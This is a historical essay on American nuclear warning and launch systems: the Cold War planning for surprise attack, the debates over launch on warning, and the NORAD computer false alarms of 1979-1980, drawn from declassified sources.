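# Nuclear warning and launch systems: planning for surprise attack, the record of false alarms, and what it implies for AI crises

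## What did a nuclear warning and launch system have to do?

A nuclear warning and launch system is the network of sensors, computers, command posts, communication lines and procedures that a government uses to detect a nuclear attack and order the use of its own nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union each built one during the Cold War (late 1940s to 1991). The first American networks were built to detect bombers, and a chain of radars across northern Canada could give several hours' warning. The intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which appeared in 1957, was a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead from one superpower to the other in about half an hour, leaving both governments only minutes of warning.

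Each side had to guard against a first strike, a nuclear attack meant to destroy its leadership or its weapons before it could launch them. A decapitating strike targets leaders and command centres so that nobody can order retaliation. Each side tried to deter both by threatening a second strike, which is retaliation by the forces that survive. For that threat to deter anyone, some weapons had to survive, along with someone who had the authority to use them and a communications link for sending the order.

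*The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975), a history written for the Pentagon, divides the American task into five jobs. First, the system had to keep an up-to-date count of forces and weapons. Second, it had to get the earliest possible warning, assess it and pass it to the leadership and the forces. Third, it had to carry the launch order and keep contact with the forces afterwards. Fourth, it had to find out what the strike had achieved and what was left for another. Fifth, it had to keep doing all this during and after a nuclear attack on the United States.

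Warning comes in two kinds. Strategic warning is intelligence that an enemy is preparing to attack, for example by dispersing its bombers or putting its forces on alert. Tactical warning is sensor evidence that missiles or bombers are already on their way.

### From the sensor to the command post

US Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated a run of false alarms and, in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, traced the route a tactical warning took at the end of the 1970s.

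Warning began with the satellites of the Defense Support Program (DSP), the first of which went into service in 1971. Their infrared sensors picked up the heat of a burning rocket motor shortly after launch, and computers compared the heat signature with those of Soviet missiles already on record. Ground radars came next. The three large stations of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), at Thule in Greenland, Clear in Alaska and Fylingdales in England, could detect ICBMs up to about 3,000 miles away and give a rough count of the warheads, with approximate times and areas of impact. PAVE PAWS radars covered submarine-launched missiles off the east and west coasts, and two older radars in Florida covered the Gulf of Mexico.

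The designers wanted both kinds of sensor because heat and radar echoes are different physical evidence, so something that looks like a missile on one will seldom look like one on the other. They had an early lesson in this on 5 October 1960, when the Thule station's radar picked up echoes from the moon and the system reported a possible missile threat. The station had opened only weeks earlier, and the first DSP satellite was still years from launch. Wainstein and colleagues write that the system predicted no points of impact and that the officers on duty treated the alarm as false.

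Sensor data went to four command posts. NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that collects and assesses warnings of air and missile attack, had its post inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and the ICBMs, had its post in Nebraska. The National Military Command Center was in the Pentagon, with an alternate at Fort Ritchie in Maryland. The satellites and PAVE PAWS sent data directly to all four posts. Every other sensor sent data only to NORAD, which analysed it and passed on the results. For a submarine attack, a duty officer at SAC could therefore compare two displays, one straight from the sensors and one from NORAD's computers. NORAD also sent filler messages continuously so that the other posts would notice at once if a circuit failed.

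### From the conference call to the launch crew

An ambiguous signal set off a telephone conference, which had three levels. In a missile display conference, the duty officers at the command posts compared their information. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the country's highest-ranking military officer), joined a threat assessment conference, and the first steps were taken to protect the forces. The president joined at the third level, the missile attack conference.

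Very few signals got far up this ladder. Hart and Goldwater count 1,544 routine display conferences in 1979, plus 78 called to evaluate a possible threat to North America. In the first half of 1980 there were 2,159 routine conferences and 69 to evaluate possible threats. There were four threat assessment conferences over the whole period. Nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference.

One of the four took place on the evening of 14 March 1980. Soviet forces were firing submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, in routine training. The computed "fan" of one missile, the area where it might land, included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. According to a White House memorandum released by the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents, SAC changed its readiness at 21:30. At 21:32 the Pentagon centre opened the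 conference, and the president's airborne command post began to roll at Andrews Air Force Base. The episode was over five minutes later, the missiles having landed in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

If the evidence had grown stronger instead, the president would have had to choose from a war plan, the Single Integrated Operational Plan, which staff officers had condensed into a "Decision Handbook". In the 1960s the handbook's questions included whether to strike only the enemy's nuclear forces or also other military targets, or cities and industry as well, and whether to spare a particular country or the government centres in Moscow. For years the officers who wrote it had to guess what a president would want. In a memorandum for the National Security Council's *NSC Annual Report* (1977), White House staff described the handbook as written "without a single clue from a President", and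 the emergency procedures they had inherited that January as neglected and rusty. Jimmy Carter was the first president to take part in the drill, and the plan changed as a result.

Planners expected communications to be failing by the time of launch, so the launch order was a short, prearranged "go code" that told crews to carry out assignments they already had. The Minuteman, the main American ICBM by the late 1960s, was deployed in squadrons of 50 missiles. Each squadron had five underground launch control centres, any two of which could fire all 50. If too few centres survived, aircraft could launch the missiles by radio, with some help from a remaining centre. Six Minutemen carried transmitters instead of warheads so that they could broadcast the go code in flight.

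### The time budget

An ICBM took about 30 minutes to arrive. A missile launched from a submarine near the coast took less, and could leave very little time after a sensor detected it. The figures below come from Wainstein and colleagues and from the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

| Incoming weapon | Sensor | Warning before impact |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM | DSP satellites | 25 to 30 minutes |
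| ICBM | BMEWS radars | about 15 minutes |
| Submarine-launched missile | Coastal radars in service around 1970 | 3 to 7 minutes |

Those minutes had to cover the evaluation, the conferences, finding the president, the decision, the transmission of the order and the launch. A 1975 RAND Corporation study, among the documents on launch policy collected by the National Security Archive (2019), estimated that it took about seven minutes from the president's decision until the Minutemen reached high altitude. That leaves about 20 minutes for everything else with satellite warning, about eight with radar warning alone, and possibly none against a submarine missile.

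The president's share of this time is usually given as three to seven minutes, but that figure is second-hand. Robert Gates, who served on Carter's National Security Council staff, gave it in his memoirs, in a story he had heard from Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. It is at least consistent with the subtraction. In 1961 Robert McNamara, President Kennedy's defence secretary, told a senator that 15 minutes would be enough to assess a warning, confer with the president, send the order and launch the alert bombers and many of the missiles, but he had only calculated this on paper. When White House staff rehearsed an evacuation to the airborne command post in July 1977, it took 19 minutes, and they were pleased with that time.

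At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon centre telephoned William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, to tell him that a radar had detected a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. The object was an old rocket body falling out of orbit. Odom later wrote that the call had made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes" (National Security Archive, *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*, 2022).

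### When to launch, and what could be called back

Bombers let a president respond to a doubtful warning without committing to an attack. In the early 1960s SAC kept half its B-52s on 15-minute ground alert, a standard based on the BMEWS warning time, and could get the whole alert force into the air in as little as 11 minutes. The crews flew to set points and went on to their targets only if they received a further order, an arrangement called positive control. If the alarm turned out to be false, they flew home.

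A missile cannot be recalled after launch. Its engines burn for a few minutes, then the warhead coasts to its target on a path that nobody on the ground can change. So a decision to launch missiles on a warning had to be right the first time. Around 1960, when the BMEWS stations were still under construction, government analysts doubted that the United States would ever permit the launch of what they called "irrecallable" missiles on the evidence of a warning system alone.

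Three policies on timing follow from this. Launch on warning means launching on sensor data before any enemy warhead has exploded. Ride-out means absorbing an attack and retaliating with what survives. Launch from under attack, the Soviet posture of the 1980s, means launching once nuclear explosions are confirmed but while the attack is still under way. American documents often use "launch under attack" for launch on warning, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined the two phrases identically, as firing once sensors have picked up an attack but before any enemy warhead lands. SAC, however, used "launch under attack" for a launch that waited for some confirmation, according to Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman officer cited by the National Security Archive. The United States wrote such an option into its war plan in the late 1970s, over objections from within the White House staff.

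A false report of missiles does little harm under a ride-out policy, because nobody fires until warheads have exploded. Under launch on warning, the same report could lead to nuclear war. But a government that rides out a real attack may lose its land-based missiles, bombers and leaders in the first half hour.

### Two ways to fail

A warning system can fail by raising a false alarm when there is no attack, or by missing a real attack, which means not recognising it in time to act. Engineers cannot simply remove both risks, because fires, sunlight and other phenomena produce infrared signals that resemble a missile's, and a sensor tuned to ignore them all may ignore a missile too. Hart and Goldwater call the balance "a continuing problem" and note that the Americans had favoured sensitivity, which is why the duty officers held so many conferences. DSP satellites also recorded launches somewhere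 in the world almost every day, as Odom (1978) pointed out to Brzezinski in *Items of Interest from the NMCC Visit*, so their operators knew well how the sensors behaved.

A country can miss an attack because its sensors fail or because people don't believe the warning. Thomas Power, who commanded SAC around 1960, openly doubted that the United States would launch its missiles before it had "definite proof" of an attack, which might mean bombs already exploding on American soil.

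The weapons also had to work whenever the proper authority ordered it, even after a surprise attack, and at no other time. Feaver (2017), a political scientist who testified on the subject before the US Senate, calls this the always/never dilemma. "Always" matters because, he argued, an enemy that believed a clever first strike could make the arsenal unusable would have a strong incentive to strike first and early. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* states the "never" requirement as a rule that weapons never launch without a legal order.

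It is a dilemma because measures that help meet one requirement tend to make the other harder to meet. The Kennedy administration introduced coded locks and extended the two-man rule, under which no one person may handle or fire a nuclear weapon alone. Commanders objected that each safeguard could jam in a war, and the arguments went on for years. Giving officers in the field the authority to launch would have guarded against decapitation, but it would also have increased the number of people able to start a war.

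Even a perfect solution to the always/never dilemma would not prevent a war started by a false warning. Suppose NORAD reports an attack that is not happening, the president believes the report and gives a lawful order to launch, and the crews obey. Every safeguard on the weapons would have worked, since they launched when ordered and only then, but the war would still be a mistake. Only the quality of the warning and the time people have to doubt it can prevent such a war.

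American officials thought an attack out of the blue was unlikely. The National Security Archive observes that they planned for it anyway because it was the worst case. The alarms that reached command posts in 1979 and 1980 came from test data, a suspect computer chip, a piece of space debris and a Soviet training launch. This pattern suggests that the dangerous events of the Cold War came from error rather than the deliberate attacks for which governments had planned their warning and launch systems.

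## Why did the United States prepare above all for a surprise first strike?

The United States entered the Second World War after Japanese aircraft made a surprise attack on its Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, on 7 December 1941. Most of the people who planned for nuclear war in the 1950s had lived through what followed. The country had years to build new ships after Pearl Harbor, but a nuclear attack on its bomber bases might leave it with nothing to fight with and no time to rebuild.

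Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, one of the most influential essays of the period, used Pearl Harbor as a precedent. A footnote quoted the commander of British forces in the Far East, who had assured the press four days before the attack that Japan did not know which way to turn. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked largely for the Air Force, thought Western commentators were making the same mistake about Moscow. They did not know how many missiles the Soviet Union had or how accurate the missiles were, and they took comfort from this, as if Soviet planners did not know either.

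### Eisenhower's scientists

By then the government had been studying the danger for several years. James Killian, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), ran the best-known study at President Eisenhower's request. By MIT's count, 42 scientists and engineers held 307 meetings with military and intelligence organisations between September 1954 and February 1955. Their 190-page report, *Meeting the Threat of a Surprise Attack*, reached Eisenhower on 14 February 1955.

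The panel briefed the National Security Council a month later. One member, Lee DuBridge, said that Strategic Air Command (SAC) should ultimately base its bombers in the United States, once it had aircraft with enough range, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 241st Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955). When the Council returned to the recommendations in August, it agreed that SAC's security was "so vital to the basic national security policy" that the Pentagon should brief members on how exposed the bombers were, according to the department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 257th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955). The Council also noted that officials would study how a warning of attack would lead to a decision and then to action.

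An exchange at the August meeting suggests that part of the fear came from planners expecting Moscow to attack as they would have themselves. General Nathan Twining, the Air Force chief of staff, was describing a war game about the damage American bombers could do to the Soviet air force. Eisenhower remarked that the planners had assumed the Soviets would target SAC just as the Americans would target Soviet bombers, and he agreed that Soviet bombers were the right first target.

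Eisenhower had little enthusiasm for long-range missiles. He told the Council that if they became the only means of waging war, "he would never wage it", and that he wanted a few as a threat but not a thousand. But the panel had urged the government to give ballistic missiles top priority, as Killian later reminded him in *Notes by Killian for Presentation to the President*. The notes also report a technical panel's finding that Nike-Zeus, the planned anti-missile system, could give the retaliatory force no protection before 1964 or 1965. Until then, the force would have to survive a missile attack without any way to shoot the missiles down.

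Congress was also pressing the country to prepare for a surprise attack. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Symington Subcommittee’s Airpower Findings* reports the conclusions of a Senate inquiry under Stuart Symington, a former Air Force secretary. The senators found that the country had become much more vulnerable to sudden attack over the previous decade, that SAC's bases allowed neither the alert status nor the dispersal it needed, and that the Pentagon had failed to build an adequate warning system.

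### The vulnerability argument

Wohlstetter's reasoning began with a RAND study he led in the early 1950s on where SAC should keep its bombers. Airfields close to the Soviet Union seemed economical, because the cost of a bomber, and of refuelling it in the air, rises faster and faster with its range. But those airfields were also easier for the Soviets to attack. Wohlstetter later estimated that the Soviets could drop 50 to 100 times as much explosive power on nearby bases as they could at intercontinental range, with more than twice the missile accuracy and very little warning. It was better to keep the bombers in the United States and use the foreign airfields mainly for refuelling, especially on the way home. The Air Force adopted this plan early in the decade.

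In his 1958 essay, Wohlstetter argued more generally that weapons deter only if they can still strike after the enemy has struck. Most Western writers believed that neither side would dare to attack once both had hydrogen bombs. Wohlstetter replied that the number of weapons a side has before an attack reveals little about how many will be left afterwards, since one old bomb from an obsolete aircraft could destroy a field full of modern bombers.

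Wohlstetter took an example from the journalist Richard Rovere, who had written that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would be enough to deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter imagined the ten bombers at ten separate bases, in shelters strong enough to survive anywhere outside the bomb crater. With so many missiles aimed at each base, each bomber would still have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving.

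Surviving an attack was only one of six requirements for a retaliatory force. The force first had to be affordable and safe to run year after year in peacetime. Once it had survived an attack, someone had to decide to retaliate and get the order through. The bombers or missiles then had to reach enemy territory, penetrate its defences, and destroy targets that the enemy might have sheltered or evacuated. Because the force had to meet every requirement, moderate weaknesses could together stop most of it. If a weapon had a 70 per cent chance of meeting each of the last five requirements, and the chances were independent, only about 17 per cent of the force would destroy its targets. The attacker could also study the whole sequence in advance and choose a moment when the defender was weakest.

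Buying more bombers would not help much. Wohlstetter put the five-year cost of a heavy bomber squadron, with its tankers, at about half a billion dollars, and the cost of a Soviet missile that might destroy it on the ground at about $16 million. Even after allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the attacker had a cost advantage of at least ten to one. He also complained that published commentators kept assuming "Western-preferred Soviet strategies", in which Soviet bombers flew in a mass over the Arctic and through the radar line.

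None of this explains why Moscow would want to attack, as critics pointed out. The diplomat George Kennan considered the American concern with surprise attack obsessive. Wohlstetter answered that a government compares the risk of striking with the risk of not striking. Soviet leaders who were losing a regional war, facing revolts in Eastern Europe, or expecting an American attack might decide that striking first was safer. This is a reasonable account of how a war could start, but it doesn't show how likely those circumstances were. Planners could not wait to find out, because a bomber or missile force takes years to change. They had to design it against a threat they could only guess at, and they tended to guess too high. In July 1960 the National Security Council's Planning Board, the staff group that prepared its papers, predicted that Soviet missiles would be a great threat to American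 cities by the end of that year. Burr (2001), in *Launch on Warning*, a collection of declassified documents, calls this an overstatement.

The essay's most lasting argument was that neither side would gain by hurrying if both had forces that could survive a first strike. If instead each could destroy the other's forces by shooting first, they would be like two gunfighters in a Western, and waiting would be extremely dangerous for either of them. A protected force would therefore reduce the risk of accidental war as well as deliberate attack, because a government that could safely wait would have time to check an alarm.

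Wohlstetter acknowledged that higher alert and wider dispersal made a surprise attack less attractive but also increased the risk of accidents, of officers acting on their own and of governments misreading ambiguous signals. He called this "a very unpleasant interaction" and wanted planners to prefer measures that reduced the danger of accident without making the force easier to destroy. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a commentary on his essay, drew the simpler lesson that American strength had to be overwhelming, although Wohlstetter had explained at length why numbers alone would not be enough.

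### What the planners built

The government decided to build the Distant Early Warning Line, a radar chain across northern Canada, in October 1953, after the Soviet Union had exploded a thermonuclear bomb. The line was nearly complete by 1960, and the first radars for detecting missiles were soon to follow. According to Wainstein and colleagues, the Strategic Air Command (SAC) stopped depending on overseas bases in the same years and put a growing share of its bombers on 15-minute alert. Even so, by the end of the decade SAC was convinced that an attack would cut its communications, and it began planning airborne command posts.

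In 1958 Eisenhower approved positive control, the rule that bombers turn back unless they receive a further order. Wohlstetter thought it a model of what he wanted. If bombers instead had orders to attack unless recalled, a single broken radio during a false alarm could start a war. With hundreds of aircraft and repeated alarms, he wrote, the chance of an accidental war would rapidly approach certainty. Eisenhower's response to the danger of a decapitating strike carried its own risks. According to Burr, he gave top commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach the president, for instance because a bomb had destroyed Washington.

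The missiles went into hardened underground silos. The first American ICBMs burned liquid fuel and could take up to 15 minutes to launch, but the solid-fuelled Minuteman could launch in seconds. SAC installed the first Minutemen in Montana in October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. Eugene Zuckert, the Air Force secretary, told President Kennedy that special safety arrangements meant these missiles would take hours to launch, but that all twenty could launch in thirty seconds once they were on normal alert. In fact, crews and contractors had improvised the safety procedures, and the missiles could already launch immediately.

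Besides fearing a surprise attack, the United States wanted this speed because its war plans listed Soviet bomber bases and missile sites as "time-urgent" targets, which it had to hit before the weapons there took off. In 1964 Zuckert counted 600 such targets and allowed 1.67 Minutemen for each, to cover the missiles that would fail, or about 1,000 in all. He asked for 1,200, and Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, held him to 1,000. A force designed to hit these targets was also useful for striking first, and the first national war plan, approved in 1960, included a pre-emptive option. Kennedy lost faith in the idea in September 1963, when he was briefed that the Soviet reply would kill 30 million Americans. He said pre-emption was "not possible for us", but the option stayed in the plan.

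Hardened silos were meant to protect missiles from a Soviet attack, while a quick launch was meant to get them out of the silos before it hit. A president who trusted the silos could wait for proof of an attack, but otherwise he had to consider launching before the Soviet warheads arrived. The Minuteman had been designed from the start to launch quickly.

### The early doubts about launching on warning

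Officials were discussing launch on warning before they had sensors good enough for it. In May 1958 Robert Fearey, a State Department official, was considering how Britain and the United States might consult each other before going to nuclear war. One of his four cases was an attack that radar had detected but had not yet landed. In that case, he wrote, "there might be time" to discuss whether the warning was accurate.

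On 3 June 1959 Jerome Wiesner, an MIT professor who advised the White House on science, recommended to Eisenhower infrared sensors that might detect Soviet missiles as they took off. He said the warning would give the United States time to ready its own missiles "so that they can be fired before they are destroyed". He and his colleagues doubted that MIDAS, the Air Force's proposed warning satellite, would work, and preferred to put the sensors on high-flying U-2 aircraft.

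The Planning Board was much less receptive to the idea in July 1960. It pointed out that the radars' 15 minutes of warning left very little time to assess the evidence, decide and send an order. Since nobody could recall a missile, the Board judged it "essential" to avoid launching on a false warning. It wanted a reliable network of detectors to report nuclear explosions on American soil. In Burr's reading of the paper, the Board accepted launching during an attack, provided someone had first confirmed that bombs were exploding.

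McNamara's view is harder to establish. In 1961 he assured a senator that 15 minutes was enough to assess a warning and launch, though Burr doubts that the slow Atlas missiles of the day could have launched that quickly. At some point in the Kennedy years, General Bernard Schriever of the Air Force tried to win his support for MIDAS by arguing that it would make launch on warning possible. One witness later recalled that McNamara was "furious" and said that the United States would never do it while he was defence secretary and Kennedy was president, even if he had to buy 10,000 Minutemen instead. Nobody has produced a document from the time to confirm this account. The record does show that McNamara decided in August 1962 not to deploy MIDAS, because of its cost, its overlap with other warning systems and the new silos, which made early warning less important. This last reason is close to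 Wohlstetter's logic.

### How satellites changed the argument

In the late 1960s, satellites and better Soviet missiles led SAC planners to reconsider firing on warning. They worried about a "pindown" attack, in which Soviet submarines would explode warheads above the Minuteman fields so that the missiles could not fly out. According to a 1968 SAC history released to the National Security Archive, the planners considered firing on warning "the best military answer" but "politically unacceptable". They hoped that better sensors and faster procedures would make it more acceptable.

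Some opponents of the arms race also supported the idea. In 1969 some senators who were fighting the plan for anti-missile defences suggested that the United States could protect its ICBMs more cheaply by firing them on warning. President Nixon's White House wanted to discredit the suggestion, and Lawrence Lynn of the National Security Council staff supplied figures on false alarms. Half of the initial reports from the over-the-horizon radars, which bounced signals off the upper atmosphere, were false. The new warning satellite was expected to produce perhaps one false alarm a year, which was a huge improvement but still meant that a two-term president could expect about eight.

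American negotiators took a similar position in arms talks with the Soviet Union in 1970. When the chief Soviet delegate mentioned that governments could now launch their silo-based missiles before an attack arrived, his American counterpart, Gerard Smith, objected that relying on fallible signals would increase the risk of unwanted war. Smith admitted privately that Soviet uncertainty about American intentions had "some deterrent value", but he thought a mistaken Soviet view of American policy was the greater danger, and he quoted the defence secretary's hope that no administration would ever adopt a strategy of launching on warning. Nikolai Ogarkov, the senior Soviet officer present, was annoyed and told an American general that, as a military man, the general ought to know the answer to Smith's question.

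Ogarkov had a point, because missile crews were training to launch on warning, whatever the diplomats were saying. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman officer, later recalled practising it "a hundred times" between 1972 and 1974.

Paul Nitze, a hawkish member of the same delegation, worried about the Soviet SS-9, a very large ICBM. If the Soviets fitted it with several warheads that could each hit a separate target, they might be able to destroy the Minutemen in their silos. In October 1970 he saw three possible responses: a first-strike capability, launch on warning, or giving up land-based missiles and relying on submarines. He said launch on warning would be "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis, but he also thought Washington might "be forced" into it. His reasoning shows why warnings about false alarms were so often overridden. A first-strike capability meant a more aggressive posture,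 and relying on submarines meant abandoning a thousand missiles, while launch on warning required little beyond what the Air Force was already buying.

### The case that the option deters

Harold Brown, a former Air Force secretary who was also on the delegation, made the argument that eventually prevailed. He wrote to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, on 3 May 1971 that a capability to launch on "unambiguous" warning would make an attack on the Minutemen "a relatively risky and unattractive" proposition. A Soviet planner would have to consider that the warheads might hit empty silos, with the missiles already on their way to the Soviet Union. Brown knew about the danger of false warning and conceded that this was not a "sure tactic". He wanted the United States to have the capability without necessarily adopting a doctrine of using it. Kissinger's own analyst, K. Wayne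 Smith, replied that in a crisis such a capability might push one side or the other to act too soon.

Frank Perez, a State Department intelligence analyst, had taken much the same position as Brown a few months earlier, adding that he was "not advocating" the policy. He thought a president might answer an attack with 200 to 300 Minutemen aimed at military targets away from cities. The physicist Richard Garwin brought the case into public debate at the end of the decade with an article in *International Security*, in which he treated launch under attack as a way to make up for the silos' vulnerability and strengthen deterrence.

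The deterrence case for being able to launch on warning requires only that Soviet leaders cannot be sure a president would refuse to do it. This made the case very hard to refute with evidence about false alarms, because a supporter could agree that launching on a warning would be reckless and reply that nobody intended to do it. But the option deters only if it looks real, so the missiles must be ready, the crews must practise and the war plan must contain the orders. Those preparations also make the option available to a president who has been wrongly told that an attack is under way.

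Some supporters also played down the chance of a wrong report. Analysts at McDonnell Douglas, an aerospace company, called the probability of a false alarm from any one system "negligible", and that of matching false alarms from two different kinds of sensor "infinitesimal". The second claim depends on the sensors failing independently, and it leaves out errors that arise after the sensors, such as the false alarm of November 1979, which began in NORAD's computers.

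In 1975, RAND analysts led by Carl Builder wanted the United States to develop the ability to launch its ICBMs under attack, for its deterrent value, but never to announce it, because the public would see it as dangerous. They also thought that saving the ICBMs was not worth committing to launch them under attack. When President Ford's National Security Council discussed the subject that December, Fred Iklé, who ran the arms control agency, called launch on warning "accident prone". Kissinger and the Pentagon's leaders were more interested in keeping the Soviets uncertain about what the United States would do. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, said it was "not to our disadvantage if we appear irrational to the Soviets".

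Officials did sometimes choose caution. To back up its claims, the Air Force wanted to stage a demonstration in which it would launch a Minuteman from California in response to a satellite warning, but the deputy defence secretary, Robert Ellsworth, cancelled the plan.

### Into the war plan

Brown became President Carter's defence secretary in 1977. In June 1978 his analysts told him that a credible launch-under-attack capability might strengthen deterrence by creating "great uncertainty" in Moscow, but was no substitute for a force that could survive an attack. It would require the president, and anyone who might have to take over, to know the warning systems thoroughly and be ready to decide within minutes. The analysts thought a president could decide that fast but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so". Another Pentagon paper, which censors have almost entirely blacked out,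 called launch on warning "dangerous, wrong, and ineffective".

A separate review of nuclear targeting repeated the worry about accidental war but still recommended a specialised option. It would use only ICBMs against a wide range of military targets while trying to limit civilian deaths. Brown accepted it as "an interim measure designed to strengthen deterrence". His directive scheduled the option for 1981 or 1982, but it entered the war plan earlier, on 1 October 1979. A SAC paper written two months later confirms the date.

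William Odom, the military assistant on Carter's White House staff, wrote a memorandum against the option that autumn. He argued that the sensors were "just not good enough" to establish that the ICBMs were under attack. The option aimed the Minutemen at some conventional forces and at Soviet silos, which would be empty because their missiles had already launched. Odom thought this would achieve little and might provoke a massive response. He also warned that if the president used the option and ordered a larger attack a few minutes later, the first explosions would destroy many of the American warheads arriving behind them, an effect planners call fratricide. He asked Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, to have Brown withdraw the option.

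His objection about the targets is the strongest, because it would hold even if the sensors were perfect. The country would have rushed to fire its most accurate missiles before they were destroyed, and many would have hit empty silos. Brown's main argument still stands, however, because an option can frighten an opponent even if using it would not be sensible. On the sensors, the November alarm a few weeks later supported both sides. It proved that the system could report an attack that was not happening, but the satellites and radars showed that the report was false.

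The National Security Archive thinks Odom's memorandum probably went no further than Brzezinski. In 1980 Carter signed Presidential Directive 59, a new policy on the use of nuclear weapons. Under the directive, launch on warning was not to be American policy, but there were to be "pre-planned options" for it.

It was also unclear whether the option would work. A Pentagon study in mid-1981 examined an attack that began with missiles from submarines. The command posts and communications would be destroyed three and a half minutes after the first missile broke the surface. No combination of systems could assess the warning, get a decision and send the order in that time, and the study rated the chance of carrying out the option as "extremely low". The United States had accepted the risk of a mistaken launch to have an option that might well fail in the surprise attack it was meant for. The Reagan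 administration responded by spending heavily on command and communications.

Under President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 13, of October 1981, the United States would not "rely on" launching its forces irrevocably on warning of a Soviet missile attack, but it would leave Soviet planners with "strong uncertainty as to how we might actually respond". It would also be ready to launch its bombers on warning, which kept the old distinction between weapons that can be recalled and weapons that cannot. The directive left launch under attack in the war plan, and during the 1980s planners extended that option from Minuteman missiles to bombers and submarine missiles.

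### What is still secret

The documents show that "launch under attack" entered the plan as an option in October 1979 and that senior officials had heard the objections. The term could mean waiting for confirmed explosions or acting on a warning alone, and nobody outside the government knows which meaning the 1979 plan used. The date when commanders first believed they could launch in time is not public either. Blair thought the capability had grown gradually, which would fit the training he received years before the formal decision.

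The record is also lopsided, because Burr's collection came mostly from civilian agencies, whose officials were more inclined to object. The military's files were still closed. Later releases have helped, but they have come slowly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy* page describes a time when all but two sentences of Reagan's directive were secret, and the National Archives' *NARA and Declassification* doesn't list a fuller release until fiscal year 2017. In the 1980s, Blair wrote a study of launch on warning and command failures for a congressional research office, but the Pentagon classified it so highly that researchers have been unable to find a copy.

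American officials accepted the risk of a mistaken launch because they believed that uncertainty would restrain Moscow. Soviet nuclear strategy is too poorly documented to show whether they were right, which is the largest gap in the evidence.

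## What went wrong at NORAD in 1979 and 1980?

In November 1979, and three more times in May and June 1980, screens at American command posts showed large Soviet attacks because of errors inside NORAD's computers. The satellites and radars were working normally and detected nothing. The false alarm at Thule in October 1960, by contrast, began with the detection of a real object, the moon.

### An unfinished computer system

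In 1972 NORAD began connecting its sensors into a single network run from Cheyenne Mountain, according to the National Security Archive. The network's central computer system was called 427M. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, investigated it after the alarms. In *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), GAO counted 84 computers and more than ten million software instructions. The country was already relying on the system when the alarms occurred, although it was unfinished. NORAD had expected it to be ready in 1976, but by 1981 the date had slipped to November of that year.

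GAO traced much of the trouble to 1970, when the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff told NORAD to use the same standard computers as the rest of the military's worldwide command network. Those machines were poorly suited to processing data as it arrived. Programmers had to write extra software for this, at a cost of nearly $3 million a year, and NORAD put off 49 warning requirements for lack of computing capacity. Eight contractors worked on the project under four Air Force contract offices, and only one of those offices was at NORAD.

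There had been smaller false alarms before 1979. In *Daily Report Item*, Odom (1978) told Brzezinski, the national security adviser, about a seven-minute threat assessment conference on 21 June 1978. A computer mistake at PARCS, a radar that picks up warheads near the end of their flight, had triggered it. An attack was unlikely from the beginning because other sensors should have detected the missiles first.

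The cause of the false warning of a submarine missile launch off Oregon on 3 October 1979 is less clear than it later seemed. Hart and Goldwater attributed the warning to a rocket body falling out of orbit. But two days after the alarm, Odom (1979) wrote in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* that further investigation had made a falling object look less probable. The radar's software should have been able to tell such an object from a missile.

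### The alarm of 9 November 1979

Shortly before nine in the morning on 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet attack, according to Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. The best account of the next few minutes is in a top-secret memorandum to Carter from Harold Brown, the defence secretary, which Odom (1979) passed on in *NORAD False Alarm*.

A simulated attack had entered NORAD's live warning display, and the system automatically sent it to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. The NORAD staff could not tell at first glance that it was false, so they began the procedures for responding to a mass raid. The Pentagon's command centre opened a threat assessment conference.

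Doubts arose within a minute because officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC) could compare NORAD's data with data straight from some of the sensors, and the two didn't match. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars had detected none and the warning satellites had detected no launches. In less than six minutes the conference concluded that there was no attack, and nobody raised the alarm to the level that would have involved the president.

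By then ten fighters had taken off, and so had the president's airborne command post, without the president or the defence secretary on board.

Accounts differ on what happened to the nuclear forces. Brown told Carter that nobody had activated nuclear-armed aircraft or ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force. Forden writes that Minuteman crews received a preliminary warning, and Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) reports that bombers and missiles went on "full alert". Brown had reason to reassure the president, but he was writing in secret within two weeks of the event, and many officers could have contradicted him. His account and Forden's can both be true, since crews can receive a warning without changing their alert status. A full alert would contradict Brown's account and probably did not happen.

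### The story of the wrong tape

Pentagon officials told reporters that someone at NORAD had loaded a training tape into the wrong computer. Forden repeats this story, and UPI (2019) still reported that NORAD's systems had treated a drill as a real attack.

The National Security Archive calls the story a distortion. NORAD was running software that simulated a Soviet attack to test the 427M computers, and the simulation "inexplicably" appeared on the regular warning display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that investigators had failed to replicate the "precise mode of failure". In March 1980 General James Hartinger told the Air Force chief of staff that he was still unsure whether the cause was human error, computer error or both.

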